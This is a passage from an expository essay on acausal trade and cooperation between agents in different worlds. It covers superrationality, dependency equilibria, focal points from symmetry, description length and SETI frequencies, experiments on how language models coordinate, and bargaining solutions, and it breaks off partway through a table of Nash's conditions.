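In the two rooms, "blue claims, white yields" and "white claims, blue yields" are equally good mappings. An agent that doesn't yet know its room expects 1.5 from either. Exact copies will break the tie in the same way, perhaps by taking whichever mapping comes first in their list. Agents who are only similar may list the mappings in a different order. They can use the wall colour to tell the roles apart, but they still need to agree on which colour gets the better role.

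Treutlein and colleagues found a similar difficulty in a game where one player has an extra task in the last round. If the players' first choices of lever don't match, they can recover by having one player switch while the other stays. The policies that are optimal under other-play use the extra task, which distinguishes the players, to decide who switches. But the task gives no reason for the player who has it to switch rather than stay. The researchers think it would be more sensible for both players to choose at random again.

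### Where superrationality applies

Superrationality gives a definite answer in the prisoner's dilemma with a twin, and its formal definition shows why the answer doesn't extend to most other games. Suppose all the players have the same set of actions, and write *u*ᵢ(*a*, …, *a*) for player *i*'s payoff when everyone chooses action *a*. An action *a*\* is superrational if

*u*ᵢ(*a*\*, …, *a*\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*a*, …, *a*) for every player *i* and every action *a*.

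In a two-player game, superrational players look only at the diagonal of the payoff table, where both players do the same thing, and choose the best outcome there. This restriction comes from Hofstadter's claim that ideal reasoners in the same situation "will necessarily come up with the identical answer eventually". In *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, Fourny (2017) applies the definition to chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, and finds that superrational players both swerve. Fourny also proves that superrational players always get at least as much as each could have guaranteed herself.

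The definition of superrationality need not pick out a single action. In Schelling's game with heads and tails, both choices are superrational. Tohmé and Viglizzo point out in *Superrational types* (2018) that players will converge only if exactly one action is superrational.

In other games no action satisfies it. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other prefers ballet. They get 2 and 1 if both go to the boxing, 1 and 2 if both go to the ballet, and nothing if they go to different places. The best outcome on the diagonal is different for each of them, so neither option is superrational. Randomising doesn't help. If both choose boxing with the same probability, the boxing fan does best when that probability is 1, and the ballet fan does best when it is 0. (Tohmé and Viglizzo give the best probabilities as 1/3 and 2/3, but those values minimise the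 players' payoffs. Their conclusion that no superrational solution exists is still correct.)

A game is symmetric if swapping the players along with their actions leaves the payoffs unchanged, and every symmetric game has a superrational action. But whether a game is symmetric can depend on how the players describe their options. Suppose the couple call their options "my favourite" and "your favourite" instead of "boxing" and "ballet". Their payoff table is then the same as the one for claiming and yielding, which is symmetric. The superrational solution is for each of them to choose by tossing a coin, with an expected payoff of 0.75. So two agents who accept superrationality also need to describe their options in the same way before they can use it to decide what to do.

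Superrationality can also give poor results in symmetric games. Tohmé and Viglizzo discuss Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, in which *n* people each decide whether to send a letter. If exactly one letter arrives, its sender wins $1,000,000, and otherwise nobody wins. In the superrational solution, each person sends a letter with probability 1/*n*. With twenty people, exactly one letter arrives about 38 per cent of the time, and each person expects about $18,900. If some feature singled out one of the twenty as the sender, someone would win every time, and a person who didn't yet know who it would be could expect $50,000.

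*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extends superrationality to games that are not symmetric. It assumes that players are rational and predict each other correctly in every possible world, including worlds in which they choose differently. The resulting equilibrium is unique when it exists, and no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. But some games have no equilibrium of this kind, and the method requires payoffs without ties. The paper notes that adding a little noise to the payoffs can remove ties. In a game like heads or tails, the noise would then determine which outcome the players reach, so agents in different worlds would have to add the same noise.

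### Many plans that correlation allows

A more general approach starts from the players' beliefs about how their actions are related, without requiring everyone to do the same thing. *Dependency equilibria* (2024) recounts that Wolfgang Spohn introduced dependency equilibria in 2003 to show how cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could be rational. A dependency equilibrium is a joint belief about all the players' actions in which each action taken has the highest expected utility conditional on taking it.

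Let *p* be a probability distribution over everyone's actions. If player *i* takes action *a*, her conditional expected utility is

*U*ᵢ(*a*) = Σ *p*(*b* | *a*) · *u*ᵢ(*a*, *b*),

where the sum runs over every combination *b* of actions the other players might take. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every action that has positive probability for her gives at least as high a value of *U*ᵢ as any alternative, and the same holds for every other player. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, she holds the others' behaviour fixed when she considers changing her own.

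Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and her partner gets nothing. If their joint belief gives a 99 per cent chance that both cooperate and a 1 per cent chance that both defect, a player who cooperates expects 3 and one who defects expects 1, so cooperating is better. This remains true as the chance of mutual defection shrinks towards zero, and in the limit both players certainly cooperate.

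The limit matters because a player can't calculate what the others would do given an action that has zero probability. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) describes this as a technical flaw in Spohn's definition. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) avoids it by defining a dependency equilibrium as the limit of distributions in which every action has some chance of occurring. It also extends the idea to Bayesian games, where players are uncertain about one another's values and options. Spohn attributes the dependence between players' actions to earlier causal contact, but civilisations that engage in ECL have never been in contact, so Treutlein attributes it to the similarity of their decision procedures and situations.

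Suppose civilisations A and B, in different worlds, each have 10 units of resources. Each can keep a unit, which is worth 1 to itself, or spend it on what the other values, which is worth 3 to the other. If A spends *x* units on what B values and B spends *y* units on what A values, A ends up with 10 − *x* + 3*y* and B ends up with 10 − *y* + 3*x*. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to keep all their units.

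| A gives | B gives | A ends up with | B ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 36 | 12 |
| 10 | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

Every row of this table is a dependency equilibrium, because any plan is one if it leaves every player at least as well off as some Bayesian Nash equilibrium (the version of a Nash equilibrium for Bayesian games). Spohn proved this for two players, and Treutlein generalised it. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after a similar one for repeated games.

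The proof constructs a belief to support the plan. Suppose there is a probability of 1 − *ε* that everyone follows the plan and a small probability *ε* that everyone plays the Nash equilibrium. If a player finds herself doing something other than her part in the plan, she must conclude that the others are playing the equilibrium too. She then gets at most her equilibrium payoff, which is no better than what the plan gives her, so following the plan is the best she can do. Letting *ε* shrink to zero gives the dependency equilibrium. (A further, even smaller probability covers actions that neither the plan nor the equilibrium uses.)

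With gifts in whole units, A and B have 76 plans that involve giving something and leave neither worse off than if both gave nothing. In 13 of them, neither civilisation could do better without the other doing worse. The theorem applies to all 76. Giving everything stands out here because A and B are mirror images, but civilisations with different resources and values would have no such obvious plan.

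Dependency equilibria do rule out some plans. In one of Treutlein's examples, a player can produce 2 units of value for each of two value systems, or 3 for her own and none for the other. Each other player is equally likely to hold either value system. With one other player, sharing is worth at most 4 to her, when the other player is certain to share too, and not sharing is worth at least 4.5, so no dependency equilibrium includes sharing. With ten other players, sharing is worth 22 to her if everyone shares, and not sharing is worth 18 if no one does, so universal sharing becomes an equilibrium.

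But dependency equilibrium leaves far more possibilities open than Nash equilibrium does. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* finds that Nash equilibria are typically isolated points, while dependency equilibria form continuous families of much higher dimension. Treutlein concludes that dependency equilibria alone won't narrow down what players in ECL should expect of one another. He suggests that the Nash bargaining solution might serve as a focal point among the possible compromises.

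### Reasoning in a circle

The folk theorem holds because a suitable belief can make almost any mutually beneficial plan rational. Suppose A believes that B will give 4 units if A gives 10, and nothing otherwise. A then gives 10 and ends up with 12, because giving any other amount would leave it with at most 10. Suppose B believes that A will give 10 units if B gives 4, and nothing otherwise. B then gives 4 and ends up with 36. Each gives what the other expected, and neither can find out what would have happened if it had acted differently. Similar beliefs would also make it rational for B to give 10 and A to give 4.

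What A's choice implies about B depends on how B reasons, but B's reasoning includes asking what its own choice implies about A, which depends on how A reasons. Exact copies avoid this circularity because they can know that they run the same computation without first knowing what either will decide. Agents who are only similar have to estimate how far the similarity goes. A may be confident that B also favours a fair compromise but have no idea whether B would count equal gifts or equal gains as fair.

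Treutlein assumes that all players share the same belief about how they will act. He acknowledges that this is too restrictive unless some mechanism, such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation, forces them to share it. Civilisations that never meet can't interact repeatedly, and simulating each other would be extremely difficult. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recovers Spohn's equilibria within its own theory of agents that predict one another, but only after adding a correlation device, which sends the agents signals before they act. A focal point would have to coordinate the agents as these signals do, but without anyone sending a signal.

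Salience can help the agents coordinate only if they are already alike in the right way. Gilbert objects that I can know an option stands out without knowing that you will choose it. This is less of a problem for two agents who know that they will reach the same view about whether to follow salience, because each can reason as if choosing a rule for both. With the scrambled doors, "take door 3" succeeds a quarter of the time and "take the red door" always succeeds, so they choose the second rule. Their similarity gives each a reason to expect the other to follow this rule, and the rule works because the red door leads both to the same garden.

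Without that similarity, the red door gives neither agent a reason to expect the other to choose it. If B pays no attention to salience, A's decision to follow a focal point is no evidence that B will too. A focal point can therefore help agents whose decisions are already correlated settle on the same plan, but it can't create the correlation.

When the gains come from separate favours, A and B can still benefit without settling on the same plan. If A follows the plan that favours A while B follows the plan that favours B, each gives 4 units and ends up with 18. That is well below the 30 each would get if both gave everything, but more than the 10 each would have without cooperation. With the doors, or with a joint project that needs two matching halves, choosing nearly the same plan gains them nothing.

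### Following a shared contract

Some defenders of acausal trade think agents could avoid much of this mutual prediction by following a shared contract. The contract is a computation. Before knowing its result, each agent agrees to let the computation guide part of its own behaviour. The result is the same wherever an agent runs the computation, just as 23 + 17 is 40 in every world, and each agent carries out its own part of that result. The contract can be far simpler than the agents who follow it, since it needs to include only what they know in common. Laws and social norms similarly govern a narrow part of many people's behaviour without requiring them to understand one another in detail.

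If A and B both consulted the same computation, or "contract", A would no longer have to predict B's prediction of A. A contract can also assign different roles, since its result can specify an action for each one, such as "blue claims, white yields". Defenders suggest that agents who can't communicate might find contracts by considering simple computations that other reasoners are also likely to consider. They expect an agent to give some influence to many such contracts at once.

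Critics ask why a huge and complicated agent in another world would follow the contract when it could ignore it and keep the benefits. In one case they discuss, a person knows that a powerful predictor in an unreachable region will donate $1,000,000 to charity if she burns $1,000, and only $1,000 if she doesn't. A defender can describe this knowledge as the contract, since it gives her a reason to burn the money and determines what the predictor will pay. But the example assumes that she knows how the predictor behaves, and finding that out was the hard part. Defenders reply that the contract's own computation should work out who else follows it. That doesn't make the task easier, because the computation has no more evidence about distant agents than the agents using it provide.

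Sceptics also object that there are too many possible partners. As agents become more complex, the number of goals they might have grows much faster than their ability to reason about other agents. For every civilisation that would reward some action of ours, there may be another that would reward the opposite, and even a superintelligence might not be able to tell which is more common. If so, the expected benefit of trying to please any particular civilisation is close to zero.

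A defender can answer that a contract deals with broad classes of agents and doesn't need to identify individuals. For example, it might require its followers to cooperate only if enough agents of a certain kind probably exist. This makes the modelling easier, but agents still have to choose from an enormous number of possible contracts. "Give as much as you would want to receive" is simple enough for many kinds of agent to think of, but so is "give nothing to anyone you can't meet". A contract coordinates only the agents who choose it, so they need a focal point to settle on the same one.

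## Focal points for agents with no shared culture

Heads, London and the Eiffel Tower are focal for people who have handled the same kinds of coins or learned the same geography. Agents in different worlds may have no language, history or senses in common. Their focal points have to be things each agent can find on its own, perhaps in the structure of the game, in mathematics or in the laws of physics.

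*Universal Schelling point*, a post to a mailing list, suggests starting from uniqueness. If Eiffel had built two similar towers in Paris, people who wanted to meet at one wouldn't know which to choose. An alien may see the world very differently from us, but it must be able to tell one thing from many to grasp the idea of a focal point. This assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't narrow the choice much because many things are unique. Two agents looking for something unique could still choose differently, for example if one picked the centre of our galaxy and the other picked the smallest positive whole number.

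### Features that survive relabelling

As with the scrambled doors, agents in different worlds can't rely on the names of their options. Goranko and colleagues imagine players in this position who might come from different galaxies. In their games everyone wins or everyone loses, and the players may use only rules that don't depend on what the options or players are called. An agent who follows such a rule has to treat two options alike if they differ only in name.

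Some coordination games are easy even without a shared culture, because the players don't have to guess what stands out to each other. Suppose three robbers are about to steal a cake from a bakery when a policeman appears and they scatter. Each must decide alone whether to go to the front door or the basement. The front door needs Casper's crowbar, the basement needs Jonathan's lantern, and both need Jesper's ladder. Casper can help only at the front door and Jonathan only at the basement, so each goes where he can help. The robbery then succeeds whichever entrance Jesper chooses.

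In other games the agents have to pay attention to symmetry. Here the first agent chooses a row, the second chooses a column, and they win only in the marked cells:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | win | | | |
| **b** | | win | win | |
| **c** | | | | win |
| **d** | | | | win |

If each agent assumes that the other chooses at random, the first takes b and the second takes D, because each of those options wins against two of the partner's four. But b and D lose together. They occupy the same position in the game with the agents swapped, so any reason for the first agent to take b that doesn't depend on names is also a reason for the second to take D. Every option except a and A similarly loses when paired with its counterpart, so Goranko and colleagues recommend a and A. In effect, each agent chooses so that she would coordinate with herself if she played both parts. This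 is close to superrationality, except that the agents work out which options correspond instead of starting with a shared list.

A row of nine identical doors is a simpler case. Only the middle door has the same number from both ends, so two agents can both pick it without knowing which end the other is counting from. Aharon and colleagues use symmetries of this kind to show how players with different ideas of what stands out can still choose the same option.

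When players win by naming the same side of a coin, the game's structure can't help them choose between heads and tails. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) points out that players who ignore the sides' names can't even distinguish this game from one in which they win by naming different sides.

The structure of a game can support more than one rule for choosing. Suppose two agents each have three options. The first option wins only if the partner also picks their first, while the second and third each win if the partner picks their second or third. An agent who wants the best chance against a partner who chooses at random takes the second or third option, each of which wins two-thirds of the time. An agent who prefers the simplest solution takes the first option, because it belongs to the only winning pair of its kind. The agents always win if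 they follow the same rule and always lose if they follow different ones. Goranko and colleagues conclude that rationality can't require both rules and arguably requires neither.

They also prove that a single procedure could solve every game that any rule of this type can solve. The procedure writes the game as a string of 0s and 1s in every possible way, takes the string that stands for the smallest number, and uses it to pick a suitable winning combination. If all agents followed this procedure, they would fail only at games like heads and tails. But countless other procedures would work just as well, so strangers have no reason to expect one another to use this one. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 general theory of equilibrium selection also ignores names, though Treutlein and colleagues note that its solution is infeasible to compute for large games.

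### The lever that pays less

A difference in payoffs survives relabelling, and it can make an option focal even if the payoff is lower. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with the game of ten levers. If all ten levers paid 1, two strangers could only choose at random, and each would expect 0.1. Making one of the levers pay 0.9 instead gives them a better option:

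| Rule that both follow | Chance of a match | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pull any of the ten at random | 1/10 | 0.099 |
| Pull any of the nine that pay 1 | 1/9 | 0.111 |
| Pull the one that pays 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

If both strangers choose the lever that pays less, they do about eight times better than if they guess among the other nine. That choice is better as long as the lever pays more than 1/9. If it paid only 0.1, guessing would be slightly better.

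In ordinary self-play, a program trains by playing both sides of a game and looks for the pair of policies that scores best together. Other-play instead maximises

*J*ₒₚ(π) = average over φ of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, *J* is the expected reward, and φ runs over every relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Suppose both policies say "pull lever 3", which pays 1. In self-play this earns the maximum score. In other-play, the relabelling makes the partner's lever 3 equally likely to be any of the nine, so the policy scores only 1/9. No relabelling can move the lever that pays 0.9, because the payoff gives it away, so a policy of pulling that lever keeps its full score.

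When Hu and colleagues trained agents by self-play, the agents earned a reward of 1 with the partners they had trained with but failed to coordinate with partners from other training runs. Agents trained by other-play earned 0.9 with both kinds of partner. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own, agents trained by other-play also scored higher with separately trained partners than self-play agents did. Preliminary results suggested that they did better with human partners too.

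An agent who chooses the lever that pays 0.9 gets nothing if her partner doesn't reason this way and pulls one of the other nine at random. She would expect 1/9 from any of those nine. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agents' designers have agreed on a learning algorithm. Treutlein and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which designers may share only general ideas, not code, parameters or random seeds. This is closer to the position of agents in different worlds, who could have arrived at the same general ideas but couldn't have compared details. Treutlein and colleagues leave the test informal because they don't know exactly what separates a general idea from a detail.

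### Short descriptions

Mathematical objects differ in ways that don't depend on their names. For example, 1 is the smallest positive whole number, and a circle has more symmetry than a square. Agents in different worlds choosing among numbers, shapes or rules might therefore look for the simplest.

Computer scientists measure simplicity by description length. Choose a universal computer *U*, meaning one that can run any program, and define the complexity of an object *x* as

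*K*_U(*x*) = the length in bits of the shortest program that makes *U* output *x*.

A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

Description length is an attractive source of focal points because few objects can have short descriptions. Only 1,023 programs are shorter than ten bits, so at most 1,023 plans can have descriptions that short. An agent that considers plans in order of description length will reach these before the enormous number of longer ones. Simple plans are therefore both rare and easy to notice for any agent that searches this way, despite the trade-off between the two.

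The difficulty is that the measure depends on the computer. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each discovered a partial solution in the 1960s, now called the invariance theorem. For any two universal computers *U* and *V* there is a constant *c* such that

|*K*_U(*x*) − *K*_V(*x*)| ≤ *c* for every object *x*.

The proof uses an interpreter, which is a program that makes one computer imitate the other. A program for *V* runs on *U* with an interpreter in front of it. The interpreter has a fixed length, so it adds the same number of bits to every program. A second interpreter lets *V* run programs for *U*, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter.

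Suppose *c* is 200 bits. A book that takes a million bits on *U* takes between 999,800 and 1,000,200 on *V*, so its complexity is nearly the same on both computers. But a plan that takes 20 bits on *U* might take 150 on *V*, while a plan that takes 30 on *U* might take only 5 on *V*. Two agents who thought like these computers would rank the plans in opposite orders. The theorem guarantees that they rank two plans alike only if the plans' lengths on one computer differ by more than 2*c*, or 400 bits here. Focal points are supposed to be simple, so the candidates will usually have descriptions too short for the theorem to guarantee their order.

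One can build a universal computer that favours any given plan. Take a computer *U* and a plan *y*. Let *V* print *y* whenever its program is a single 0. If the program starts with 1, *V* ignores the 1 and runs the rest as *U* would. *V* can compute everything that *U* can, but *y* now takes one bit, and everything else takes one bit more than on *U*. This computer seems rigged, because someone has built *y* into it. But calling it rigged requires a standard of simplicity for computers, and choosing that standard raises the same problem again.

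The problem also arises without contrived machines. Two agents who need to name the same number between 900 and 1,100 might both look for a round one. An agent that uses base ten will choose 1,000, but one that uses binary will probably choose 1,024, because in binary 1,024 is a 1 followed by ten zeros and 1,000 is 1111101000.

A defender can reply that minds are not arbitrary computers. Any agent capable of science presumably counts, compares quantities and recognises equality, so the number 1 and the idea of an equal share may be simple for all such agents. This is plausible for the very simplest ideas, but it is a guess about how minds develop, and the invariance theorem doesn't support it. Even agents that define complexity in the same way would have practical trouble, because no program can calculate the complexity of every object. An agent can find a short description, but in general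 it can't prove that no shorter one exists.

### Constants of nature

Astronomers who search for signals from other civilisations face this problem in practice. A sender who wants to be noticed has to choose a frequency, and a listener has to guess which one. Cocconi and Morrison (1959), in *Searching for Interstellar Communications*, proposed listening near a wavelength of 21 centimetres, or about 1,420 megahertz, where hydrogen, the most common element in the universe, emits radio waves. According to Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*, they expected aliens to choose a frequency that other civilisations might already be monitoring for other reasons.

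Schelling used the proposal as an example of a focal point in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Massive Science quotes his footnote, which describes the hydrogen line as "a unique, objective standard of frequency" that every observer in the universe must know. So the idea that focal points might work without a shared culture dates from the beginning of the theory.

Astronomers have since proposed many other "magic frequencies". Wright (2020), in *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI*, added a set based on the natural units of the physicist Max Planck. Planck constructed his units from the speed of light, the strength of gravity and the constant that relates a photon's energy to its frequency. He thought they would keep their meaning for "extraterrestrial and non-human cultures". A photon with one Planck unit of energy would be far too energetic to use as a signal, so Wright scales the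 energy down:

*E* = *E*ₚ · αⁿ,

where *E*ₚ is the Planck energy, *n* is a whole number and α is the fine-structure constant, a pure number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Each step lowers the energy, and so the frequency, by a factor of about 137. With *n* = 13 the result is visible light with a wavelength of about 610 nanometres. With *n* = 15 it is a microwave signal at 26.16 gigahertz, and with *n* = 16 a radio signal at 190.9 megahertz.

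Wright acknowledges that this involves many arbitrary choices. Physicists use two versions of Planck's constant, which differ by a factor of 2π. Another civilisation might base α on the charge of a quark, which is a third of the electron's, scale the energy by a different number, or start from the mass of the electron instead of the Planck energy. Wright works out four alternative sets of frequencies. The relative motion of sender and receiver also shifts the frequency, so the sender has to correct for its motion relative to some standard of rest. Wright considers four standards, including the centre of the galaxy and the afterglow of the Big Bang. Combined with the original set of frequencies and its four alternatives, these give at least twenty versions of the same idea.

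What stands out may also depend on the alien's profession. An observational astronomer might find hydrogen the obvious choice because everyone with a radio telescope detects it, while a theoretical physicist might prefer fundamental constants because nobody could build a transmitter without understanding physics. Wright sees no strong argument that his frequencies are better than the others. He suggests looking for a measure of simplicity that holds in every mathematical tradition, but such a measure would have to avoid depending on the choice of computer.

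He contrasts the search with a 2006 television programme in which teams found each other in New York within hours. They met at the Empire State Building and in Times Square, which they all knew from films and New Year's Eve broadcasts. We can be sure of sharing very little with an alien species. An engineering approach described on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, therefore keeps signals simple and bases them on properties of the space between the stars that both sides can observe.

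Senders and receivers can make up for poor guesses in ways that agents in different worlds can't. A sender can transmit on many frequencies at once. Modern receivers can listen to billions of channels at the same time, so a listener no longer has to guess the exact frequency. A good guess still helps, because noise in billions of channels will sometimes look like a signal, and astronomers have to ignore all but the strongest apparent signals. A listener who checks only two or three frequencies can take fainter ones seriously.

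The two sides are also causally connected. If a signal arrived, the listener would learn that she had guessed correctly, and if nothing arrived, she could try elsewhere. No search has confirmed a signal, so nobody knows whether the hydrogen line works as a focal point, but in principle someone could find out. An agent that cooperates with an agent in another world will never learn whether the other chose the same plan, so it can't correct a bad guess.

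Physical constants also have a more limited reach. They can serve as focal points across distant regions of our own universe, where hydrogen emits at the same wavelength as it does here, but not for agents in a universe with different physics, if such universes exist. A sender and a listener don't mind which frequency they both use, but agents dividing the gains from cooperation care which plan they reach, and they can't work out from the hydrogen line or α how much each should give.

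### How language models choose

Nobody can ask an alien to name a city or a number, but researchers have put such questions to large language models, computer programs that learn from enormous amounts of text. Ballestero and colleagues tested 16 models and 301 people in the United States in November 2025. They used twelve open questions, such as "name a colour" and "name a positive number". One group could give any valid answer, another won a reward for matching a partner, and a third won a reward for giving a different answer from a partner. The researchers put each question to each model 50 times under each condition, for a total of 28,800 responses. They then calculated how often two responses would agree:

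| | Answering freely | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Copies don't match every time because language models choose their words partly at random, but they match more than twice as often as people do. Their similarity is a disadvantage when they need to give different answers, as with the copies that had to take different roles. Even when matching meant losing the reward, copies gave the same answer 27 per cent of the time.

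The models changed their answers when they tried to match. Only 5.8 per cent of their numbers were 1 when they answered freely, but 78.8 per cent were when they tried to match. But copies of one model, listed as Claude-4S, agreed less often when they tried to match, falling from 89 per cent of the time to 79 per cent.

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on the multiple-choice questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked each question 90 times, 30 times with the options in each of three random orders, so that models couldn't coordinate by choosing a position on the list. The models agreed more than people did when simply picking an answer, but when trying to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People used several kinds of cue in Nottingham, while GPT-oss-120B, the model the researchers examined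 most closely, tended to choose options in the middle of a range.

Longer reasoning didn't improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list, which amounted to choosing at random because the options were shuffled. Telling the models to choose whatever was most salient to people also had little effect. But when Aharon and colleagues told them to choose the option with the most cultural relevance to humans, the models coordinated as well as people or better on both sets of questions.

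The same researchers tried a version of the bargaining table in which two players assign every disc to one player or the other, and both are penalised if they disagree. They paired two models with recorded choices by university students. The students would have earned an average of 18.8 points with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one, while both models earned about 28.5. The larger model disagreed with the students less often, and its behaviour resembled a strategy of giving each disc to the closer player.

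In another test, based on 65 real cases, models had to mark on a map where a missing hiker would turn up. They did best when prompted to look for places that would stand out. This prompt reduced the average error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres in the 36 cases where the hiker had ended up near something like a trail junction or a stream crossing. Over all 65 cases it reduced the average error by only 11 metres, so looking for salient places helps an agent find someone only if that person has gone to one.

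These experiments show that agents without human bodies or lives can use focal points. They are weak evidence about alien minds, because the models learned from human writing what stands out. An alien might well choose the number 1, but it would have no reason to choose e, the most common letter in English text, as about half of the models did when trying to match on a letter of the alphabet. The instruction that helped most in Aharon and colleagues' experiment was an appeal to human culture.

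Similar training probably also explains much of the agreement between different models. Companies train them on overlapping text and build them in similar ways, yet different models matched each other much less often than copies of the same model did. Agents that shared no texts could do far worse. Even models trained on human writing differed from people on what stood out in the Nottingham questions, and Aharon and colleagues warn against assuming that models and people share a cultural and perceptual background.

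A more informative experiment would let agents develop separately, without human text, and then test which options they found salient. The lever game comes closer, since its agents learned only from the game. But Hu and colleagues chose the learning method that all the agents used and built in the feature that the agents coordinated on.

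## Bargaining solutions as focal points for a compromise across worlds

To divide the gains from cooperation, agents in different worlds need a rule that turns everyone's options and values into a plan. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, offers several such rules, called bargaining solutions. Treutlein thinks one of them could be a focal point across worlds, because agents who never meet could each derive it from a few simple principles.

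His main example, adapted from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, has two players, Alice and Bob, who live in separate worlds and each care about what happens in both. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each can spend them on Alice's values, Bob's values, or both. Every unit either player spends on Alice's values is worth 1 to her. Bob has diminishing returns, so *x* units spent on his values in one world are worth √(2*x*) to him. With no deal, each spends everything on their own values, so Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

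They can do better. The last half-unit that Bob spends on himself adds only 0.16 to his utility, while the first half-unit that Alice spent on him would add 1. If each gave the other half a unit, Alice would still have 10 and Bob would have 4.

### Why everyone needs the same weights

Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators maximise a compromise utility function, which multiplies each person's utility by a weight and adds up the results. For Alice and Bob, this means maximising

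*u*(Alice) + *w* · *u*(Bob),

where *w* is the weight on Bob's utility. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi supports this form. If a compromise utility function always respects a preference that everyone shares, it must be equivalent to a weighted sum.

Someone who maximises this sum spends *w*²/2 units on Bob in their own world, because any further unit would add more to the sum if it went to Alice. Suppose each leans towards their own values, so Alice uses a weight of 1 and Bob uses a weight of 3. Alice then spends 0.5 units on Bob and Bob spends 4.5 on himself, so Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 4. If both had used a weight of 2, each would have spent 2 units on Bob, and Alice would have got 11 while Bob still got 4.

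The waste comes from a difference in exchange rates. With those weights, spending slightly more on Bob in Alice's world would raise his utility at a rate of 1 per unit, while spending slightly less on him in his own world would lower it at only a third of that rate. Whenever the rates differ, both can gain from a swap. Oesterheld argued in 2017 that everyone should use the same weights, though he had no general proof that unequal weights are wasteful. Treutlein later proved that they are for utilities that add up across worlds, provided that the agents' options vary smoothly. If the options have kinks, slightly different weights may not be wasteful.

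This result makes the agents' task much easier. When utilities add up across worlds, an agent who knows the weights can maximise the sum in its own world without working out what anyone else is doing. It no longer has to guess a whole plan, only a set of weights. (Some values don't add up in this way. Someone who wants at least one proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere has no use for a second one.)

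But the result doesn't determine what the weights should be. In Alice and Bob's case, any weight between about 1.58 and 2.24 leaves both better off than no deal. Equal weights (*w* = 1), perhaps the most obvious focal point, would give Alice 14 and Bob 2, which is less than he could get alone. Equal weights also aren't well defined, because utility has no natural unit. If we doubled all of Bob's numbers, they would still represent the same preferences, but equal weights would then lead to the plan that gives Alice 11 and Bob 4 on his original scale.

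### Putting utilities on a common scale

One way to put people's utilities on a common scale is to score each person's worst outcome as 0 and best outcome as 1. Oesterheld rejects this method because it can leave people worse off than they would be without a deal. If a millionaire and a beggar give their preferences equal weight, the millionaire spends half her resources on the beggar's wishes and gets little back. Someone who cares mostly about an outcome that is rarely attainable would also lose, because ordinary decisions would hardly affect her score and the compromise would usually favour others.

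Oesterheld finds variance normalisation more promising. It rescales the utilities so that they all vary by the same amount across the possible outcomes. Owen Cotton-Barratt showed that, under certain assumptions, variance normalisation is the only compromise that gives every player the same voting power.

Treutlein gives a counterexample with two players who have two options each. The first player's payoff comes first:

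| | Second player takes a | Second player takes b |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes a | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| First player takes b | −1, 3 | −4, 2 |

With no deal, both players take a and get 0. If we treat the four outcomes as equally likely, the two players' utilities already have the same variance, so the compromise maximizes their sum. The highest sum is 2, which requires the first player to take b while the second takes a. This leaves the first player 1 worse off than with no deal, while the second gains 3.

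A defender could reply that these two have no reason to make a deal, since the second player can't help the first. But variance normalisation also fails for Alice and Bob, who do have something to trade. If every way of splitting each person's resources is equally likely, Alice's utility has a variance of 125/12 and Bob's has a variance of 5/3. Dividing each utility by its standard deviation gives Bob's a relative weight of 2.5. Alice then gets 8.75 and Bob gets 5, so she would do better with no deal. The method also depends on which outcomes an agent counts and how likely it thinks they are, and agents in different worlds may disagree about either.

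Oesterheld's own criterion is that everyone should expect the same gain from the compromise. This brings back the problem of units, because the agents need a common scale to tell whether two gains are equal. Oesterheld thinks a mistake would matter less here, since it would change only the sizes of the gains and leave nobody with a loss.

Sometimes no set of weights is enough to specify a compromise that benefits everyone. Oesterheld imagines three people who own two strawberry cakes and four vanilla cakes between them, and whose enjoyment of each flavour is proportional to how much they eat. They could redistribute the cakes so that all three gained. But maximising a weighted sum gives each flavour entirely to one person, so at least one of the three gets no cake. If the weights make two people tie for a flavour, the sum is the same however they share it, so the weights don't determine the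 split. Treutlein therefore prefers to choose the outcome directly and work out the weights afterwards.

### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

The mathematician John Nash published the best-known rule for choosing an outcome in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, the outcome that counts as what happens without a compromise. If player *i* gets *d*ᵢ at the disagreement point and *x*ᵢ under the compromise, the Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximises

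(*x*₁ − *d*₁) × (*x*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*x*ₙ − *d*ₙ),

considering only outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point. This rule doesn't need a common unit. Doubling Bob's numbers would double his gain in every outcome, and so double every product, and the same outcome would still come first.

Nash showed that his solution is the only one that meets four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
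|---|---|
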